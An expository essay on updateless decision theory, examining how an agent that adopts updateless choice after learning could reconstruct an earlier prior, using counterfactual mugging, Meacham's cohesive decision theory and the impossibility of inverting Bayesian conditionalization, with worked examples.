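# Reconstructing an earlier prior to act on after learning

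## Updateless choice and the agent that adopts it late

Updateless choice is an approach in decision theory. An agent that chooses in the usual way takes the act that looks best given everything it knows. An updateless agent works out which plan looked best before its information arrived, and follows that plan even when its present knowledge favours another act. To compare plans, it needs a set of earlier probabilities. An agent that has been updateless from the beginning can keep using the probabilities it began with, but one that becomes updateless after learning a good deal must first decide which earlier probabilities to use.

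### Credences, policies and the ex ante view

A credence is an agent's degree of confidence in a proposition, a number from 0 to 1. Suppose an urn holds five red balls and five white ones, and someone draws them out blindly one at a time. Before the first draw, an agent that knows the urn's contents should have a credence of 1/2 that the second ball will be red. If the agent then learns that the first ball is red, its credence should drop to 4/9, because four of the remaining nine balls are red. The agent's prior is its credence before it takes a given piece of evidence into account, here 1/2, and its posterior is its credence afterward, here 4/9. Both terms are relative to the evidence, so the 4/9 will be the prior for whatever the agent learns next.

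The rule that leads from prior to posterior is conditionalization. On learning E, the agent's new credence in A is its old credence in A given E:

P_new(A) = P_old(A given E) = P_old(A and E) / P_old(E)

In the urn, the prior credence that the first two balls are both red is 2/9, and the prior credence that the first is red is 1/2. Dividing 2/9 by 1/2 gives 4/9.

A policy is a plan that assigns an act to each situation the agent might find itself in. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, treat it as a mapping from observations to actions. To judge a policy ex ante is to judge it from before the information arrived, and so by the prior. Macé, Clifton and Kollin, in *Open-minded updatelessness*, write the value of a policy σ as

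U(σ) = Σ p(σ → o) · u(o)

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes o, u(o) is how much the agent values an outcome, and p(σ → o) is the probability of that outcome supposing that the agent implements σ. An updateless agent finds the policy with the highest U and then does whatever that policy assigns to the situation it has in fact observed. The ordinary, "updateful" agent skips the policy and maximizes expected value by its posterior. DiGiovanni (2024), in *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, draws the contrast in these terms, and his definition of the updateless agent refers only to the policy that is best by "some prior". Which prior that should be is a further matter.

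For most decisions the two ways of choosing lead to the same act. When the payoff after a red ball depends only on what the agent does after a red ball, the agent can pick the best act for each observation separately, and those acts together form the best policy. Wei Dai (2009) used the urn to show this in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, the post from which updateless decision theory grew. His algorithm never explicitly updates. It searches for the mapping from past draws to predictions that earns the best average score over all the orders in which the ten balls could come out. The best mapping gives red a probability of 1/2 at first and 4/9 after one red ball, the same probabilities as conditionalization. Economists and statisticians call the general property dynamic consistency, which means that the plan that was best beforehand is still best once the data are in. According to *Dynamically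 Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026), it holds in any decision problem for an agent that updates by conditionalization (a Bayesian) and whose prior comes from outside the problem.

That result covers ordinary statistical problems, in which nobody tries to predict what the agent would do with data it never received. If somebody does, the agent's payoff in one situation can depend on what it would do in another, and the agent can then no longer choose each act separately without loss.

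### Counterfactual mugging

*Counterfactual Mugging* (Vladimir Nesov, 2009) gives the standard example. Omega, an honest and reliable predictor, flips a fair coin. If the coin lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have handed over the $100 on tails. The game happens once. The coin has landed tails, and Omega has explained all this and is asking for the money.

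| Policy | If heads | If tails | Value before the flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay on tails | +$10,000 | −$100 | +$4,950 |
| Refuse on tails | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Before the flip, the policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, and refusing is worth $0. When the agent sees tails and conditionalizes, its credence in tails rises from 1/2 to 1, so the heads payoff no longer counts and paying is worth −$100. An updateful agent therefore refuses, but an updateless agent pays because it still uses the value calculated before the flip.

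An agent that heard of the game in advance could get around the difficulty with a contract. Nesov suggests promising a third party $1,000 if one refuses Omega, which would make refusing the more expensive option. Agents with different theories of choice have reason to bind themselves like this. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) makes this point about a related problem, for followers of both causal and evidential decision theory. Causal decision theory rates an act by what it would bring about, and evidential decision theory rates an act by what one should expect on learning that one had done it. Nesov rules out such a contract by stipulating that his agent learns of the game only after the coin has landed.

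The structure of the problem does not require an artificial figure like Omega. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, describe a card game that they regard as equivalent. Alice draws a card that is High or Low with equal chance, and she may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability p that the card is High, under a scoring rule that makes honesty his best strategy, and Alice loses p² dollars. If she draws Low and shows the card, she loses nothing. But Bob reasons well about Alice, so if she is someone who shows Low cards, he will take a hidden card to be High, and she will lose a dollar whenever she draws High. Showing Low cards therefore costs her 50 cents on average, while never showing a card costs 25 cents. Once Alice holds a Low card, she is in the position of the agent facing Omega, because the policy that was cheaper beforehand now costs her 25 cents that she could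 save by showing the card.

The expected value of the policy of paying Omega depends entirely on the prior. If the agent judges the policy using a credence q in tails, it is worth $10,000 − $10,100 × q, which is positive for any q below about 0.99 and falls to −$100 when q is 1. The payer and the refuser agree about the facts and the arithmetic but disagree about q. A follow-up post from 2009, *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability*, asked where the two figures of 0.5 in the calculation come from. Demski, in *Two Types of Updatelessness*, adds that in some problems the updateless choice benefits the agent that makes it, whereas in counterfactual mugging the gains go to other possible selves that the agent no longer believes exist. He concludes that the claim of higher expected value is "quite subjective" in such a case.

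### The late adopter

In Dai's design, the programmer fixes the agent's prior at the start by giving it a list of the possible worlds it cares about, with a weight for each, and the agent never revises the weights. Human beings have no such list, and neither does a machine built to choose in some other way. If an agent without such a list becomes convinced that it should have been updateless all along, it is a late adopter, meaning an agent that takes up updateless choice after learning relevant facts.

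The simplest option for a late adopter is to use its current credences as its prior. Macé and colleagues use "time 0" for the moment whose epistemic perspective the agent adopts when it goes updateless, so this agent sets time 0 to the present. It then chooses policies without updating on anything it learns afterwards. In the discussion of his post, DiGiovanni recommends that an agent that rewrites itself become updateless with respect to the prior it has at the time of the change, and says this is compatible with having updated on everything it learned before.

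Suppose an agent adopts updateless choice on a Tuesday. Omega flipped a coin on Monday, the agent knows it landed tails, and Omega is still asking for $100. Omega will flip another coin on Wednesday on the same terms. By the agent's Tuesday credences, a policy of paying on Wednesday's coin is worth $4,950 and a policy of paying on Monday's is worth −$100. So the agent will pay if Wednesday's coin lands tails, but it refuses to pay for Monday's. It can't get any gain that depended on not yet knowing something it knew by Tuesday.

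Soares and Fallenstein found the same pattern when they asked what a follower of causal decision theory would turn itself into if it could rewrite its own decision procedure at a time t. They concluded that it would become an agent that does well against predictors in problems that begin after t but still does badly in those that began earlier. They illustrate this with a blackmail case. A researcher has copied an agent's original source code and can release a virus that will cost each of them $150 million unless the agent pays $100 million. The researcher will release it only after becoming confident that the agent would give in. The agent can rewrite itself after the theft but before the researcher decides, and a firm resolution to refuse would protect it, because the researcher could foresee that resolution from the stolen code. The causal reasoner does not make the change, because it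 cannot causally influence the copy the researcher is studying and so regards that copy's behaviour as settled. The obstacle here is the agent's view of causation rather than lost credences, but the agent again treats everything before its chosen starting point as fixed.

To recover the earlier gains, a late adopter would have to move time 0 back. It would now choose a reconstructed prior, a set of credences that stands in for a standpoint before it learned, and then follow the policy that is best by those credences. For Monday's coin, the obvious choice gives tails a credence of 1/2, and an agent that adopts it pays the $100. The agent that pays never receives the $10,000, because that gain comes only if the coin lands heads. In that case, Omega would have predicted what the agent would do after tails, including any change of mind, and would have rewarded an agent disposed to reconstruct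 the prior and pay.

Reconstructing an earlier prior is usually harder than it is in the coin case, where Omega tells the agent that the coin was fair. Few of the things an agent knows come with an earlier probability attached. The agent cannot always look up what it used to think, because it may have had no opinion about the matter before it learned the answer. Any credences it did have were the product of still earlier evidence. Conditionalization also discards information that the agent would need to reverse it. Demski and Garrabrant point out that following the earlier self's plan makes sense only if the earlier self could foresee all the situations that might arise, and a realistic agent keeps thinking of new ones.

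### Four questions for a reconstructed prior

A late adopter therefore has to choose its prior, and proposals differ over how. Four questions help in judging any of them.

1. Does the proposal pick out one distribution? Macé and colleagues take a theory of how to set priors as an input to their model and leave open which theory it should be. The choice can reverse the advice. A commenter on Nesov's post imagined a second predictor, No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. If p is the prior credence that one will meet No-mega instead of Omega, then being a payer is worth $4,950 × (1 − p) and being a refuser $10,000 × p, so paying is the better policy only when p is below about 0.33. Two late adopters who both find themselves facing Omega, and who both reconstruct a prior from before the meeting, can reach opposite answers because one sets p at 0.2 and the other at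 0.5.

2. Does it ignore the agent's known position? The agent knows that the coin landed tails, and the knowledge can seep into its estimate of how likely tails was. If it settles on 0.995, the policy of paying comes out at −$49.50 and it refuses, much as it would have done without any reconstruction. In a discussion of coins whose outcome is a mathematical fact, a commenter on Demski's post described the task as one of amputating knowledge, and asked how the operation works and how far back one should rewind.

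3. Does the agent have reason to act on it? Stastny (2023), in *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT*, asks what could move someone who was not born an updateless agent to behave like one, given that this means doing something that is, to a first approximation, bad by one's current lights. The burden is heavier for a prior that the agent has put together after the fact than for one it really held. It is heavier again for a prior that belongs to somebody else: as one participant in the discussion of Demski's post remarked, an agent should not give up $10 for the sake of $1 million in a world that it always thought incredibly unlikely, merely because Omega thought that world likely.

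4. Can anyone steer it? The agent itself is the first suspect, since one that would like to keep its $100 need only settle on a credence in tails above 0.99. Other parties may have a hand in it too. Macé and colleagues model a game of Chicken, in which two players are on a collision course and each hopes that the other will swerve. Alice has never considered that her opponent might be crazy and hold course whatever she does. A perfectly sane opponent who can predict her holds course on purpose, the possibility of a crazy one occurs to her, she revises her prior to make room for it, and if she gives it enough weight she swerves.

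## Reasons to act on an earlier prior after learning

A late adopter that resolves to be updateless may be committing to follow, in problems that come up later, the policy that looks best today. Or it may be undertaking to honour commitments that it would have made in the past but never did. Only the second requires a reconstructed prior, and the usual reasons for making commitments do not cover it.

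### Commitments from now on and commitments never made

Suppose an agent decides on Tuesday to pay Omega if Wednesday's coin lands tails, and a bookmaker offers even odds on the same coin. The agent bets $5,050 on tails. If the coin lands heads, it receives $10,000 from Omega and loses the bet. If the coin lands tails, it wins the bet and pays Omega $100. Either way it ends up $4,950 richer. An agent that would refuse to pay Omega cannot find an even-odds bet that leaves it richer either way. But nobody will offer even odds on Monday's coin once everyone knows it landed tails, so an agent that pays Omega for Monday's coin loses $100 and has no winning bet to offset the loss.

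Being able to rewrite its own decision procedure doesn't help an agent that has already seen tails. Suppose it must choose between a successor that will pay and one that will refuse. Since it is certain of tails, it values the first at −$100 and the second at $0. If it maximizes expected utility by its present credences, it evaluates rewriting itself like any other act and has no reason to choose the successor that pays. This is true even if it believes that its choice of successor is good evidence of what Omega would have predicted, because the prediction affects its money only if the coin landed heads.

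*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* points out that an agent must do two things to act as it would ideally have precommitted to act: choose a decision rule instead of a single decision, and stop conditioning on its observations. Comparing whole policies is not enough, because an agent that does so while still conditioning on tails will refuse.

Soares and Fallenstein found that a follower of causal decision theory that could rewrite itself would likewise commit itself only from then on. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), which defends choosing as though one were fixing the output of one's decision procedure everywhere it runs, counts the rewriting against causal decision theory, arguing that a theory that recommends its own replacement as soon as possible is not a strong candidate for the correct account of rational choice. It adds that defenders of all the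 rival theories could agree that it would be great news to hear that a beloved daughter chose in the way the paper recommends, since such agents get more of what they want out of life. That is a good reason to hope that she has always chosen that way, but if she starts only after the coin has landed tails, she will lose $100.

### The Binding Principle

The refuser might defend itself by saying that it would gladly have committed to paying if it had had the chance. *Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2010) examines a general form of this defence, drawn from work by Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne. Meacham calls it the Binding Principle. Under this principle, a counterintuitive result does not count against a theory of decision making if it arises only for agents who cannot bind themselves. An agent can bind itself, in this sense, if it has an extra act available that leads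 directly to the outcome of following a whole plan.

The Satan's Apple case prompted the Binding Principle. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, the first half the apple, the next a quarter, and so on. He offers them to Eve one by one, faster and faster, so that he finishes within two minutes. The whole apple is worth 1 unit to Eve, and each piece is worth its share of that. If she takes infinitely many pieces, she will be expelled from Eden, a loss of 10 units. Whatever she does with the other pieces, taking any single one never changes whether the total is finite or infinite, so she always gains by taking it. She therefore takes them all and ends up 9 units worse off than if she had taken none. If she could bind herself to stop after some finite number of pieces, she would do so and stay in Eden. According to the Binding Principle, her expulsion shows only that the ability to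 bind oneself is useful, not that ordinary decision theory is at fault.

Meacham rejects the principle because a problem with binding acts is different from the one Eve faces, and doing well in that problem would not make her result in this one any less bad. He accepts the weaker claim that if no rule of choice could avoid a bad result without binding, then no rule deserves blame for failing to avoid it. But this doesn't help ordinary decision theory, because some rules keep Eve in Eden without binding acts, and he constructs one.

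### Cohesive decision theory

Meacham's rule tells an agent to choose the acts that it would have wanted to bind itself to. He calls it cohesive decision theory. It ranks what he calls comprehensive strategies, which are policies that assign an act to every decision problem. A decision problem consists of the credences and utilities that the agent has at that point, together with the acts open to it. The value of a comprehensive strategy CS is

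CoEU(CS) = Σ ic(w : CS) · iu(w)

where the sum runs over the possible worlds w, iu(w) is the utility that the agent initially gave to w, and ic(w : CS) is its initial credence in w on the supposition that it acts in accordance with CS. The agent performs whatever act the best strategy assigns to its present problem. An agent that initially took Omega's coin to be fair will therefore pay on tails, whether or not it ever made a plan to do so.

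This formula has two drawbacks for a late adopter. The agent needs to know its initial credences, and it has to go by its initial utilities even if it has since come to value other things. An agent that used to care about the happiness of sentient beings and now cares only about money would have to go on promoting happiness. Meacham's other version avoids both:

CoEU₂(CS) = Σᵢ cr(icᵢ) Σⱼ icᵢ(wⱼ : CS) · u(wⱼ)

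Here u stands for the agent's current utilities, each icᵢ is a credence function the agent might have started with, and cr(icᵢ) is its current credence that it started with icᵢ. The agent calculates a policy's expected utility under each icᵢ and averages the results, weighted by cr(icᵢ).

Suppose the agent has seen the coin land tails and cannot remember its initial credence in heads. It has a credence of 0.6 that it initially thought the coin was fair, in which case its initial credence in heads was 0.5. It has a credence of 0.4 that it initially thought the coin was a trick coin, in which case that credence was 0.001. The weighted average of the two possible initial credences is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.001 = 0.3004.

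Whether this is high enough depends on the prize. Let h be the credence in heads that the agent uses to judge policies, and let V be the prize Omega would have paid on heads. The policy of paying $100 on tails is worth h × V − (1 − h) × $100, which is positive when h is greater than 100/(V + 100). The threshold is 1/101, or just under 0.01, for the usual prize of $10,000, and 5/11, or about 0.45, for a prize of $120.

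| Credence in heads used to judge the policy | Value of paying, $10,000 prize | Value of paying, $120 prize |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (coin thought fair) | +$4,950.00 | +$10.00 |
| 0.001 (trick coin) | −$89.90 | −$99.78 |
| 0.3004 (average) | +$2,934.04 | −$33.91 |

So the agent pays when the prize was $10,000 and refuses when it was $120. In the $120 case, it refuses even though it thinks its earlier self would probably have favoured paying, because the expected loss from paying under the trick-coin credences is much larger than the expected gain under the fair-coin credences. The averaging version is therefore a compromise among the earlier selves the agent might have had, and its choice can differ from that of the most likely one.

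### The argument for reconstruction

Counterfactual mugging is not among Meacham's cases, but his paper supplies most of an argument for paying:

1. By its initial credences, the agent would have bound itself to pay if it had been able to.
2. An agent's inability to bind itself does not excuse a rule of choice for a bad result that another rule would have avoided.
3. The agent should therefore follow a rule that prescribes the acts it would have bound itself to, even if it had never heard of the rule at the time.
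4. An agent that does not know its initial credences can estimate them.

So a late adopter that has seen tails should estimate its initial credences, and pay if paying is the best policy under those credences.

Premise 1 requires that there was a time when the agent did not know the outcome and would have wanted to pay. Some agents never had such a time. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor has put $1 million in a box only if it foresaw that the agent would leave a second box, containing $1,000, untouched. Meacham considers a variant in which the agent's first credences already include what is in the boxes. He says one can't accuse such an agent of passing up riches it expected, because it never expected to gain by leaving the $1,000. By the same reasoning, an agent that came into existence knowing that Omega's coin had landed tails would have had no commitment to honour. Whether it should pay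 then depends on what "initial credences" means, and Meacham mentions three possibilities: the agent's actual first credences, the credences it ought to have with no evidence at all, and those an ideal subject would start with in its situation.

Premise 2 is easier to accept for Satan's Apple than for Omega. Eve learns nothing that changes her view of the plan, and following ordinary decision theory leaves her worse off than if she had stopped. By contrast, an agent that refuses Omega on tails ends up $100 better off than one that pays. Paying does better only on an average that includes heads, which the agent knows did not come up. One can agree with Meacham that Eve's expulsion counts against ordinary decision theory and still deny that refusing Omega is a bad result of the same kind. Much of the support for the argument must therefore come from something other than Satan's Apple.

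The argument applies to late adopters only because of Premise 3. Michael Bratman, David Gauthier and Edward McClennen have proposed rules under which an agent should carry out plans or commitments it actually made. Cohesive decision theory, as Meacham stresses, requires no earlier commitment, willpower or foresight. But it has odd consequences. Meacham describes an alcoholic who enjoys the company at her local bar but expects that she would give in and drink if she went. Under cohesive decision theory, she should go, because going and staying sober is the best policy if she keeps to it, and the formula leaves out the chance that she won't. A late adopter could make the same mistake if it is unsure that its new way of choosing will last.

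### Whether to act on present credences

Several people have objected to Meacham by asking why an agent should choose the acts that seem reasonable by its initial credences rather than its current ones. He replies that it depends on what "reasonable" means. If the reasonable act is the one that maximizes expected utility by current credences, the objection assumes ordinary decision theory and so begs the question. If it is the act that cohesive decision theory prescribes, an agent that follows the theory already does what is reasonable by its current credences, since its strategy takes those credences as an input. If the critic is instead asking why anyone should believe the theory, Meacham answers that we are justified in believing it to the extent that it gives the intuitively correct prescriptions.

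The reply succeeds as a defence, because a conflict with the rule that cohesive decision theory was meant to replace does not refute the theory. But a follower of cohesive decision theory who called the refuser irrational for ignoring its initial credences would beg the question in the same way, so the reply gives the refuser no reason to change its mind. Such a reason would have to come from intuitions about cases, and people's intuitions about Omega differ.

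The critic can also object without mentioning expected utility. The agent's current credences take account of more evidence than its initial ones, and it relies on them to judge what is true, so the critic asks why it should choose using a less informed view. A defender of cohesive decision theory can answer that the agent accepts that the coin landed tails and uses its initial credences only to weigh policies against each other. This seems right, but the two sides still disagree about whether an outcome that the agent knows did not happen can give it a reason to part with $100. The averaging version doesn't settle that either. It uses only present credences and utilities, but the credences that determine the ranking of policies are about the agent's former opinions, and its present certainty about the coin still has no effect on that ranking.

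An agent unsure whether updateless choice is correct might pay Omega as a hedge. Let p be its credence that updateless choice is correct, and suppose it weights the dollar value each theory assigns to paying by its credence in that theory. Paying is then worth $4,950 × p − $100 × (1 − p), which is positive for any p above about 0.02. With the $120 prize, p would have to be above 0.9. The hedge can therefore justify paying when the forgone prize was very large, but it assumes that a dollar of value under one theory can be traded against a dollar under the other, and many people who refuse to pay Omega would deny that.

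### What loyalty to an old prior costs

Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (updateless decision theory) tests how far an agent should keep acting on its prior. A coin lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100, and the agent pays. A week later Omega asks again because of the same coin flip, and explains that it will return every week forever. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have brought $10,000 in every week for which it predicted that the agent would pay on tails. The prior still gives heads a credence of 1/2, so each payment looks as good as the first, and an updateless agent never stops paying.

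By the hundredth week the agent has handed over $10,000. Demski suspects that many people who were happy to pay at first would by then feel foolish for spending so much on a world that never existed. He expects them to feel this more strongly if Omega uses a digit of π instead of a coin. One could answer that the forgone gains have grown at the same rate, to $1 million, so only the amounts have changed. But this also makes the case a useful measure, because an agent that thinks it should stop at some point does not accept that the prior alone determines what to do.

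Demski himself worries that the prior may be bad. Discussions of Omega stipulate that the coin is fair and that the agent's prior fits the problem. A real agent needs a broad prior to learn what world it lives in, and a broad prior gives some weight to very strange possibilities. Demski imagines a prior that gives a 50% chance to Lizard World, whose inhabitants richly reward anyone with a policy of choosing updatefully. If the reward is large enough, an updateless agent with this prior refuses Omega on Earth because of the lizards, even though it knows they do not exist. The prior gives the agent a reason to refuse, but Demski denies that this makes it a good reason.

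Demski considers a requirement he calls Eventual Learning. The agent chooses updatelessly, but it uses a prior that lags behind its evidence and eventually includes every fact. If the prior were always a year out of date, the agent would pay Omega for about a year, about $5,200 in total, and then stop. It could still pay when Omega came with a newly flipped coin. Demski does not endorse Eventual Learning as a true norm. He offers it mainly to show that updateless choice can amount to a refusal to learn.

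In a footnote he tries a different limit, in which the heads and tails branches bargain with each other. The agent has $500, and Omega will come five times. The agent picks the number of payments that maximizes the product of its final wealth in the two branches.

| Payments | Wealth if heads | Wealth if tails | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | 4,200,000 |
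| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | 0 |

The agent pays twice. Demski admits that the analysis is rough, since the agent in the tails branch gains nothing from the deal and has no reason to bargain unless the deal is part of a larger one. Still, the analysis shows that an agent could give weight to an outcome that didn't happen without being willing to ruin itself for it.

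An agent that took in every fact at once would avoid these problems, but it would have others. In the game of Chicken, a driver who waits to see what her opponent does, and then does whatever is best for her, will never crash. But because her act depends on his, an opponent who foresees this can make her swerve every time by holding course. If she decides in advance to hold course whatever he does, he can't exploit her in this way, but if he has made the same decision, they crash. When others can predict or influence the information an agent receives, making its acts depend more on that information lets it respond better to the facts but also makes it easier to exploit. An updateless agent can learn the facts and use its prior to decide which of them its acts will depend on. Agents with different priors will decide differently.

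The danger of exploitation is a good reason for an agent to commit itself from now on, because the commitment may still deter an opponent who has yet to move. It is a much weaker reason to pay for Monday's coin, because Omega has already done whatever it was going to do about that coin, and nothing the agent resolves today can change that.

### Unrealised outcomes as a matter of value

The agent might instead pay because it cares about what would have happened if the coin had landed heads. On this reading, the weight it gives to heads is a value, not a belief. The agent is certain that the coin landed tails, and it would be no more mistaken about the world than someone who gives money to strangers.

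The payment thresholds then measure how much the agent cares about the heads world. With the $10,000 prize, it should pay if a dollar gained in the heads world matters to it more than 1/100 as much as a dollar lost in the actual one. With the $120 prize, the heads dollar must matter more than 5/6 as much. The agent's behaviour toward Omega doesn't reveal whether this weight is an old credence or a present concern, because only the product of weight and payoff enters the calculation.

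*reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment* makes a related proposal. The post keeps the recommendations of the style of decision theory associated with the forum LessWrong, but bases them on a consideration outside decision theory, something like "cooperating with your past self". This is loyalty to a person who once existed, so it would not apply to an agent with no relevant past self. Someone who learned of the coin and its result at the same moment, for example, never had an earlier opinion to be loyal to, but could still care about the heads world.

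If the weights are values, the objection about present credences no longer applies, since the agent is acting on what it now believes and wants. But the argument then applies only to agents that care about the heads world, and an agent that cares only about the actual world makes no mistake when it keeps its $100. An agent that does care about the heads world has no obvious need to reconstruct its earlier beliefs, because it can ask itself directly how much that world matters to it. A late adopter has something to get right about the past only if the weights are credences. It then has to work out from its current beliefs what it believed, or should have believed, before it learned.

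## Why Bayesian conditioning cannot be reversed

A late adopter knows its present credences and often knows what evidence led to them. It generally can't calculate its prior from these by running conditionalization backwards, because many different priors lead to the same posterior.

### Many priors for one posterior

Suppose an agent has learned E and now has the posterior Q, so that Q(E) = 1. Take any probability distribution R that gives E a probability of 0, and any weight L that is greater than 0 and at most 1. Mix Q and R into a candidate prior:

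P(A) = L × Q(A) + (1 − L) × R(A)

An agent that started with P and then learned E would arrive at Q, whatever L and R are. The proof has three steps.

1. The candidate prior gives E a credence of L, because P(E) = L × 1 + (1 − L) × 0.
2. For any proposition A, P(A and E) = L × Q(A). This is because Q is certain of E, so Q(A and E) is the same as Q(A), while R(A and E) is 0.
3. By the rule of conditionalization, the new credence in A is P(A and E) / P(E) = L × Q(A) / L = Q(A).

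Conversely, every prior that leads to Q on learning E has this form. Q contains no information about L, the agent's prior credence in E, or about R, what the agent would have believed on learning that E was false.

In the urn example, seeing a red ball took the agent's credence in red on the second draw from 1/2 to 4/9. But suppose the agent had started with a credence of only 0.1 that the first ball would be red, and had been sure that a red ball would follow a white one. Its prior credence in red on the second draw would then have been 0.1 × 4/9 + 0.9 × 1, or about 0.94, and seeing a red ball would still have taken that credence to 4/9. With suitable choices of L and R, the prior credence could have been any number strictly between 0 and 1.

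This assumes that the agent can say what E was. Sometimes it can't, because its credences shifted in response to an experience that it has no words for. Huttegger's *Superconditioning* (2024) builds on a theorem by Persi Diaconis and Sandy Zabell that covers such cases. They showed that when the number of possibilities is finite, any shift in credences could have come from conditionalization on some proposition, which may lie outside the agent's own vocabulary, provided that the prior gave positive credence to every possibility that has positive credence in the posterior.

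An agent whose credence in rain is now 0.9 could have started at 0.01 and then noticed something that was certain to appear if rain was coming and had a 1 in 891 chance of appearing otherwise. Gyenis and Rédei (2017), in *General properties of Bayesian learning as statistical inference determined by conditional expectations*, reach the same limit for a much more general form of conditionalization. A posterior alone therefore rules out only the few priors that gave no credence to something the agent now regards as possible.

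### Why the missing information matters for policies

The ex ante value of a policy σ splits along the same lines as the prior. If the choice of policy makes no difference to how likely E is, then

U(σ) = L × U_Q(σ) + (1 − L) × U_R(σ)

where U_Q(σ) is the policy's expected value by the posterior and U_R(σ) is its expected value by R. The agent can calculate U_Q from what it believes now. It needs L and R for the rest.

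When nobody is predicting the agent, it doesn't need L and R, because policies that differ only in what it does after learning E have the same U_R. Omega's offer makes U_R differ between paying and refusing, so an updateless choice between them depends on L and R, which the agent no longer has.

Three agents that have watched Omega's coin land tails illustrate this:

| Prior credence in heads | Present credence in tails | Ex ante value of paying | Better policy |
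|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | +$4,950.00 | Pay |
| 0.001 | 1 | −$89.90 | Refuse |
| 0.99 | 1 | +$9,899.00 | Pay |

The three have the same credences about the coin now, and no examination of those credences could reveal which of them should refuse.

The agents in the table differ only in L, their prior credence in tails, but R can matter as much. Suppose the agent is sure the coin was fair but suspects Omega might not have had $10,000 to give. Let r be the agent's credence that Omega could have paid, given heads. Paying is worth 0.5 × r × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100, which is positive only if r is above 0.01. If the agent's only opinion about Omega's funds was conditional on heads, the agent lost that opinion when it conditionalized on tails.

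The agent also can't get back to its prior by learning more. Weisberg notes in *Varieties of Bayesianism* that once an agent has conditionalized on E, its credence in E stays at 1 whatever else it conditionalizes on. Evidence that contradicts E can't lower it, because the formula would require dividing by zero. Some theorists avoid the division by treating conditional probabilities as basic, so that an agent can be certain of tails and still have credences conditional on heads. Such an agent could keep R but would still lack L, because its unconditional credence in heads is 0.

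### Dividing by the likelihoods

The prior can be recovered if the agent remembers how strongly each hypothesis predicted the evidence. The likelihood of a hypothesis H is the probability of the evidence given that hypothesis, P(E given H). By Bayes's theorem,

P(H given E) = P(H) × P(E given H) / P(E)

Solving Bayes' theorem for P(H) gives the posterior divided by the likelihood, times P(E). Since P(E) is the same for every hypothesis, the agent can recover the priors by dividing each posterior by its likelihood and rescaling the results to add up to 1.

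Suppose an engineer sees a boiler's warning light come on and now has a credence of 0.9 that the boiler is faulty. She remembers that the light comes on in 80% of faulty boilers and 20% of sound ones.

| Hypothesis | Posterior | Likelihood | Posterior ÷ likelihood | Prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.125 | 0.69 |
| Sound | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.31 |

The calculation also yields L and R. The two quotients add up to 1.625, so her prior credence that the light would come on was 1/1.625, or about 0.62. If the light had stayed off, her credence in a fault would have been 0.36.

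The method works only if no likelihood is zero. The likelihood of seeing tails if the coin landed heads is 0, and so is the agent's posterior credence in heads, so recovering the prior would require dividing zero by zero. Any prior credence in heads below 1 is consistent with that posterior. An agent therefore can't recover the prior of a refuted hypothesis from its posterior, and in counterfactual mugging the refuted hypothesis is the one under which the agent could have received $10,000.

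The agent can sometimes get around this by considering hypotheses about the coin instead of its outcome. Suppose that after seeing tails it has a credence of 1/3 that the coin was fair and 2/3 that it was a trick coin that lands heads once in a thousand flips. The likelihoods of tails are 0.5 and 0.999. Dividing each credence by its likelihood and rescaling gives a prior of almost exactly 1/2 for each kind of coin, which implies a credence in heads of about 0.25. Under that prior, the policy of paying was worth about $2,425. The agent can recover its earlier credence in heads this way because seeing tails didn't rule out either kind of coin.

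But the inversion requires the likelihoods, which are themselves part of the prior. P(E given H) is P(E and H) divided by P(H), and both numbers come from the agent's credences before it learned E. An agent that remembers its likelihoods has therefore kept part of its prior and uses it to restore another part. This is easy to miss in the boiler and coin examples because known frequencies supply the likelihoods. Anyone who understands what a fair coin is can work out that it had a 1/2 chance of landing tails. Many hypotheses don't come with such numbers. Suppose a driver in the game of Chicken sees her opponent hold course. The likelihood that he would do this if he were sane depends on what she thinks sane people do, and she may think something different now than she did before.

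A small mistake about a likelihood can also produce a large mistake about the prior. If the engineer wrongly recalls that the light comes on in 5% of sound boilers, she will calculate a prior of 0.36 for a fault instead of 0.69. The formula also gives the right prior only if she updated correctly. If she overreacted to the light and raised her probability to 0.95, it will return a prior of about 0.83, which she never held.

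### Updating without certainty

Part of the difficulty comes from the agent's becoming completely certain of what it learns. Richard Jeffrey proposed a more general rule for evidence that is less than certain. Weisberg explains it with his example of a cloth that someone sees by candlelight. It looks red, but it might be green or blue. Divide the possibilities into cells E₁, E₂ and so on, here the three colours, exactly one of which is true. If the observation changes the credences in the cells from P(Eᵢ) to Q(Eᵢ), then the new credence in any proposition H is

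Q(H) = Σ P(H given Eᵢ) × Q(Eᵢ)

This is Jeffrey conditionalization. It assumes that the observation bears only on the colour, so the credence in H given each colour stays the same. Ordinary conditionalization is the special case in which the credence in one colour becomes 1.

Suppose the cloth is a sock, and a woman wonders whether it is hers or her roommate's.

| Colour | Credence before looking | Credence after looking | Credence that it is hers, given the colour |
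|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Green | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Blue | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Her credence that the sock is hers rises from 0.43 to 0.67. If she wrote down the first column, she can apply the rule again with those numbers as her new credences in the colours. Because the last column never changed, this returns her credence that the sock is hers to 0.43 and all her other credences to their old values.

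If she takes the sock into daylight and becomes certain that it is red, the same note is no longer enough. Her credence that the sock is hers is now 0.8, and she has lost her earlier credences of 0.5 given green and 0.1 given blue. She would have had to write those down too. In terms of the earlier proof, an agent that keeps some credence in every cell keeps R and has to record only L.

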